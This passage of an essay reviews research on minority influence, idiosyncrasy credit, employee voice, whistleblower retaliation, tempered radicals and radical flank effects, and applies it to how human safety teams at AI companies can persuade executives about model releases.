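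Gabriel Mugny tested rigidity more directly, using political opinions instead of colours. In experiments published in 1982, participants read texts from minority groups such as ecologists and antimilitarists. The rigid versions contained slogans that put the group "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme. In the flexible versions, the group was only "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers judged both groups equally consistent but generally moved further towards the flexible one on the issues it had raised. On related issues that the text hadn't mentioned, the two groups usually had the same effect. Butera and colleagues also describe a few studies in which a rigid minority that seemed dogmatic pushed people away from its position.

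Mugny explained this by dividing the majority into the powerful, who set the rules, and the population that lives under them. He thought a minority must be uncompromising towards the powerful, or nobody will see it as a real alternative, but should negotiate with the population. In an AI company, that would mean holding firm with executives but being flexible with engineers about how and when they install a safeguard. This advice suits a safety team less well, because Mugny's minorities wanted to win over the public, while a safety team needs a decision from the same executives it would be confronting.

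Nemeth also studied a negotiation in which compromise clearly helped. According to the revision site tutor2u, groups of four had to agree on compensation for the victim of a ski-lift accident, and one member, a confederate, argued for a low sum. When he refused to move, he had little or no effect. When he offered slightly more, the others were much more likely to compromise too, according to Save My Exams, another revision site. Compromise is easier on a sum of money than on many safety questions. A team can accept one week of testing instead of two, but a compromise over whether to release a model that has failed its tests may leave the danger almost unchanged. The others may also have moved because the confederate had made a concession, without thinking his position any more correct.

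### Public agreement and private change of mind

A person can agree with a dissenter without saying so. After the 1969 experiment, Moscovici's participants judged colours alone, on a scale from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent pair started calling the colours green earlier on the scale than people who hadn't. In the 1976 experiment, only the consistent minority had this effect. The majority drew far more "green" answers in public but didn't change what people said when they were alone.

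Maass and Clark drew the same distinction with opinions in a 1983 experiment. Participants read about an imaginary discussion in which four people took one side on gay rights and one person took the other. Participants moved towards the majority's view if they expected the group to learn their own, and towards the lone dissenter's if they expected their own to stay secret.

Moscovici thought people compare themselves with a majority because they want to fit in, but examine a minority's claim because they want to know whether it could be true. Later work supports only part of this. A 1994 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments, confirmed that minorities generally have more effect in private and on related questions than in public. It also found that consistency had a strong effect, according to Save My Exams. But it did not support Moscovici's claim that majorities change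 only public behaviour. In one of his best-known experiments, hearing a minority call a slide green seemed to alter the afterimage people saw. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found that majorities could produce the same effect. People probably just looked harder at the slide after somebody gave a strange answer.

Private influence also depends on people taking the dissent seriously. In 1984 Mugny told some participants that the task involved optical illusions, which gave them an easy explanation for any disagreement. The minority then had no influence on them, in public or in private. A safety team faces the same risk whenever colleagues can attribute a warning to alarmism, which supports Nanda's claim that people stop listening to safety staff who exaggerate.

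Private agreement does little for a safety team if the launch goes ahead anyway. When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed with launching Challenger, some of the Thiokol engineers listening still disagreed, but none of them spoke up. Procedures can bring such views into the open, as anonymous voting did in Electroworks's risk workshops. A private change of mind may also affect later decisions. In a 2003 study of how people define drugs, a minority's influence on others' private views was still measurable ten days later, though safety policies last much longer than that.

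Dissent can improve a decision even when nobody adopts the dissenter's view. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) asked groups to find a standard figure hidden inside more complicated ones. Participants found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned when a minority of two gave an unusual answer than when a majority of four gave it, whether or not that answer was right. The number of recommendations a company accepts may therefore understate a safety team's contribution, though the company would need to give people time to reconsider after the team objects.

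### What happens to the person who won't move

Stanley Schachter studied how persistent dissent affects the dissenter. In his experiment, clubs of about eight to ten people discussed how to treat a juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. Each club also had three confederates. One agreed with the group throughout. Another argued throughout for the opposite position, usually a long jail sentence. The third dissented at first and then came to agree with the group.

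The members talked more and more to the persistent dissenter, trying to change his mind. They eventually began to give up only in clubs whose members were interested in the topic and keen on the club. When they nominated each other for committees, they tended to give the persistent dissenter the dull correspondence work and keep him off the prestigious executive committee. On everything Schachter measured, they treated the dissenter who had come round no worse than the member who had always agreed. This is good evidence for the first half of the argument against strict positions, that persistent dissent reduces access to important jobs. The experiment didn't test whether a dissenter who kept a good committee seat could later use it to change anything.

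Minorities also seldom win outright. *Conformity and Deviance* reports that in experiments with mock juries, the majority's opinion prevailed about 90% of the time and the minority's about 5%. A safety team's chance of success could be lower, because an advisory team can't prevent a launch, whereas a determined minority on a jury can at least prevent a verdict by refusing to agree. But it could also be higher, because an adviser may need to persuade only one executive and can bring test results that the others haven't seen.

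Unlike most of these laboratory groups, a company can also get rid of a dissenter. Moscovici's participants had to sit through all 36 slides with the people who called the slides green. A 1979 experiment by Sharon Wolf found that consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily reject them. Many AI companies are more like those groups than like a room of strangers. The participants also had almost nothing at stake, while a product manager who accepts a safety team's advice may miss a launch date. The experiments help show how people interpret firmness and concessions, but their percentages don't carry over to a company.

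### Earning the right to disagree

Edwin Hollander proposed a different route to influence from Moscovici's. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), he tried to explain how leaders can follow a group's norms closely and also change them. He argued that they conform first and change the norms later. A member who meets the group's expectations and proves competent builds up "idiosyncrasy credit", a store of good impressions that lets the member depart from those expectations. Each departure uses up some credit. When none is left, the group no longer regards the person as a member.

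Hollander thought members earned credit through competence at the group's main task and through other qualities, such as being likeable or having status elsewhere. He also thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same departure from the group's norms. If so, a famous chief scientist would lose less credit than a junior evaluator for objecting to a release in the same words.

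In *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence* (1960), Hollander had groups of students work on a series of problems with a confederate who was right much more often than anyone else. The confederate also broke the group's agreed procedures, from the start in some groups and only after following them for a while in others. Groups accepted his advice more readily if he had followed the procedures first. This supports Nanda's advice to build a reputation before drawing on it. But the confederate's offences were things like speaking out of turn, so the experiment does not show that giving way on substance also helps a competent person to be heard. Everyone could also see when the confederate had solved a problem, whereas a safety team gets little credit for the harm it prevents.

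The theory doesn't favour conformity in every role, because Hollander distinguished what a group expects of everyone from what it expects of someone in a particular position. He wrote that a leader who plays safe can lose status if people look to that leader for new ideas. A company that really expects its safety staff to find problems should think less of a reviewer who never objects. Whether a team loses credit by objecting therefore depends partly on what leaders have told everyone the team is for. Naval Reactors has made dissent an expectation, and its staff look for minority opinions when nobody offers one.

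### How managers judge suggestions and warnings

Management researchers have borrowed Hirschman's word "voice" for employees' attempts to change how their organization works, and some also count speaking up to defend current practice. Burris, in *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (2012), compared challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. His field study used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. He also ran two experiments.

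Burris found that managers rated people who spoke up in more challenging ways as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. Burris attributed this to these people seeming less loyal and more threatening. The research included experiments as well as a survey, which matters because a survey alone can't rule out that weaker employees simply complain more. For a safety team, the lower endorsement is more worrying than the lower rating, because it means the challenge itself made managers less willing to adopt the idea.

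Other researchers divide voice into promotive, which points out opportunities, and prohibitive, which warns of a risk or objects to how people are doing things. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) pooled earlier studies and found that employees who used more promotive voice tended to perform better at their jobs, while those who used more prohibitive voice tended to perform worse. This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Managers may give lower ratings to people who bring bad news, or people in badly run jobs may both perform worse and have more to warn about.

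Ethics staff who present a safeguard as a way to improve the product are in effect turning a prohibitive message into a promotive one, and these findings suggest they are right to expect a better response. But a team that thinks a model is too dangerous to release still has to say so.

A good relationship with the manager may not help as much as Hollander's theory suggests. In a 2019 study, researchers expected employees who felt close to their leaders to raise more challenging concerns, and leaders to be more receptive to them. "Neither was true," one of the researchers said in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*. Employees who value the relationship may be reluctant to risk it, so they may never use their credit. The study doesn't refute Hollander, because a close relationship isn't the same as a reputation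 for competence, but it suggests that goodwill alone may not give a team influence.

Restaurant staff differ from safety staff in ways that could push the results in either direction. Restaurants don't hire waiters to find faults, so a waiter's criticism may look disloyal where a safety evaluator's would look like part of the job. But a manager can weigh a waiter's one complaint against the hundreds of meals the waiter has served, while an executive may hear little from a safety evaluator except warnings.

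### Employees who exposed fraud

Retaliation is easier to study when the misconduct later becomes public. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all 216 reported cases of fraud in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to watch for fraud, did not find most of it. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part, with employees exposing a little under a fifth of the cases.

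Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose identity Dyck and colleagues knew, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. Money affected who came forward. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money it recovers. This matters especially in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% elsewhere.

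The 82% figure covers people who helped expose apparent fraud by their employers. It leaves out anyone who quietly persuaded a manager to correct the accounts, so it doesn't measure the risk of objecting at work. An honest company would also have less reason to punish an employee who objected. The figure is a better guide to what happens when someone reveals a secret that could ruin the company, though even then it relies on what the employees themselves said happened.

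AI safety staff who go public often have a harder time proving their case than people who report fraud. Fraud is a crime, so an investigator can eventually establish whether the accusation was true. A release that a safety researcher considers reckless may be legal, and it may cause no harm even if the researcher estimated the risk correctly. The employer can then present the dispute as a difference of opinion followed by a breach of confidentiality.

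### Tempered radicals

In a 1995 article, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully used the term "tempered radicals" for employees who are committed both to their organization and to a cause at odds with its culture. These employees avoid both open rebellion and surrender. Some safety researchers fit the description closely, since they want their company to do well but think its whole industry is moving too fast.

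Meyerson and Scully wrote that tempered radicals often work through small wins, which are limited changes they can achieve without much permission and that show colleagues what else might be possible. Google's ethics team won a change of this kind when it got gendered pronouns removed from Smart Reply. Tempered radicals also learn to speak the organization's language without losing their own, and they maintain ties with people outside who share their cause.

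Meyerson and Scully were aware of the pull towards conformity. Someone who postpones a difficult demand until they have more power may no longer want to make it by then. Buteau and Bagiński feared the same for researchers who stay silent. Outside ties can help because friends who don't work for the company may notice the change before the employee does. But communicating with outside organizations has become one of the riskier parts of the job for OpenAI's safety staff.

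The article drew on interviews and on the two women's own experience, so it can explain how people manage divided loyalties, but it can't show how often they succeed or whether tempered radicals change more than open critics do. A small win is valuable to a safety team only if it prevents real harm or leads to further changes, and ten improvements to a chatbot's manners won't make up for a release that the team should have stopped.

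### Whether radicals help moderates

A strict critic might help accommodating colleagues by making their requests look modest, which researchers who study social movements call a positive radical flank effect. The critic might also hurt them by making everyone with similar views look extreme, as Nanda feared.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. The second group was always the same moderate one. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery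 trucks with blood.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.31 to 73.15 in a second experiment on climate change. Each increase is about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. If you picked one person at random who had read about the radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time.

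In the animal rights experiment, support for the group that used radical tactics fell by 0.95 points, four times as much as support for the moderates rose. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports a similar loss of support across three experiments, whose examples of extreme tactics included inflammatory rhetoric. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports more mixed results. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment (485 participants) and reduced support for the radicals in the American one (455 participants).

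A radical agenda by itself barely helped the moderates. It didn't increase support for them in either experiment, though participants in the animal rights experiment identified with them more. In that experiment, it also reduced support for the group that held it by 1.93 points, even more than radical tactics did. On this evidence, a researcher who courteously makes a very demanding request may lose support without making anyone else's request look more reasonable. But the participants were members of the public judging campaigns to change how they eat and travel. An executive who has seen a model's test results might find a demanding request reasonable.

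The experiments also made the two groups easy to tell apart. The groups had different names, and participants read about them one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues note may have encouraged participants to contrast them. The researchers expected the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convinced the public that the groups were really one. Executives could easily link two members of the same safety team in the same way. An outside campaign is therefore more likely than a confrontational colleague to make a safety team look moderate, especially if the team can credibly say it has nothing to do with the campaign.
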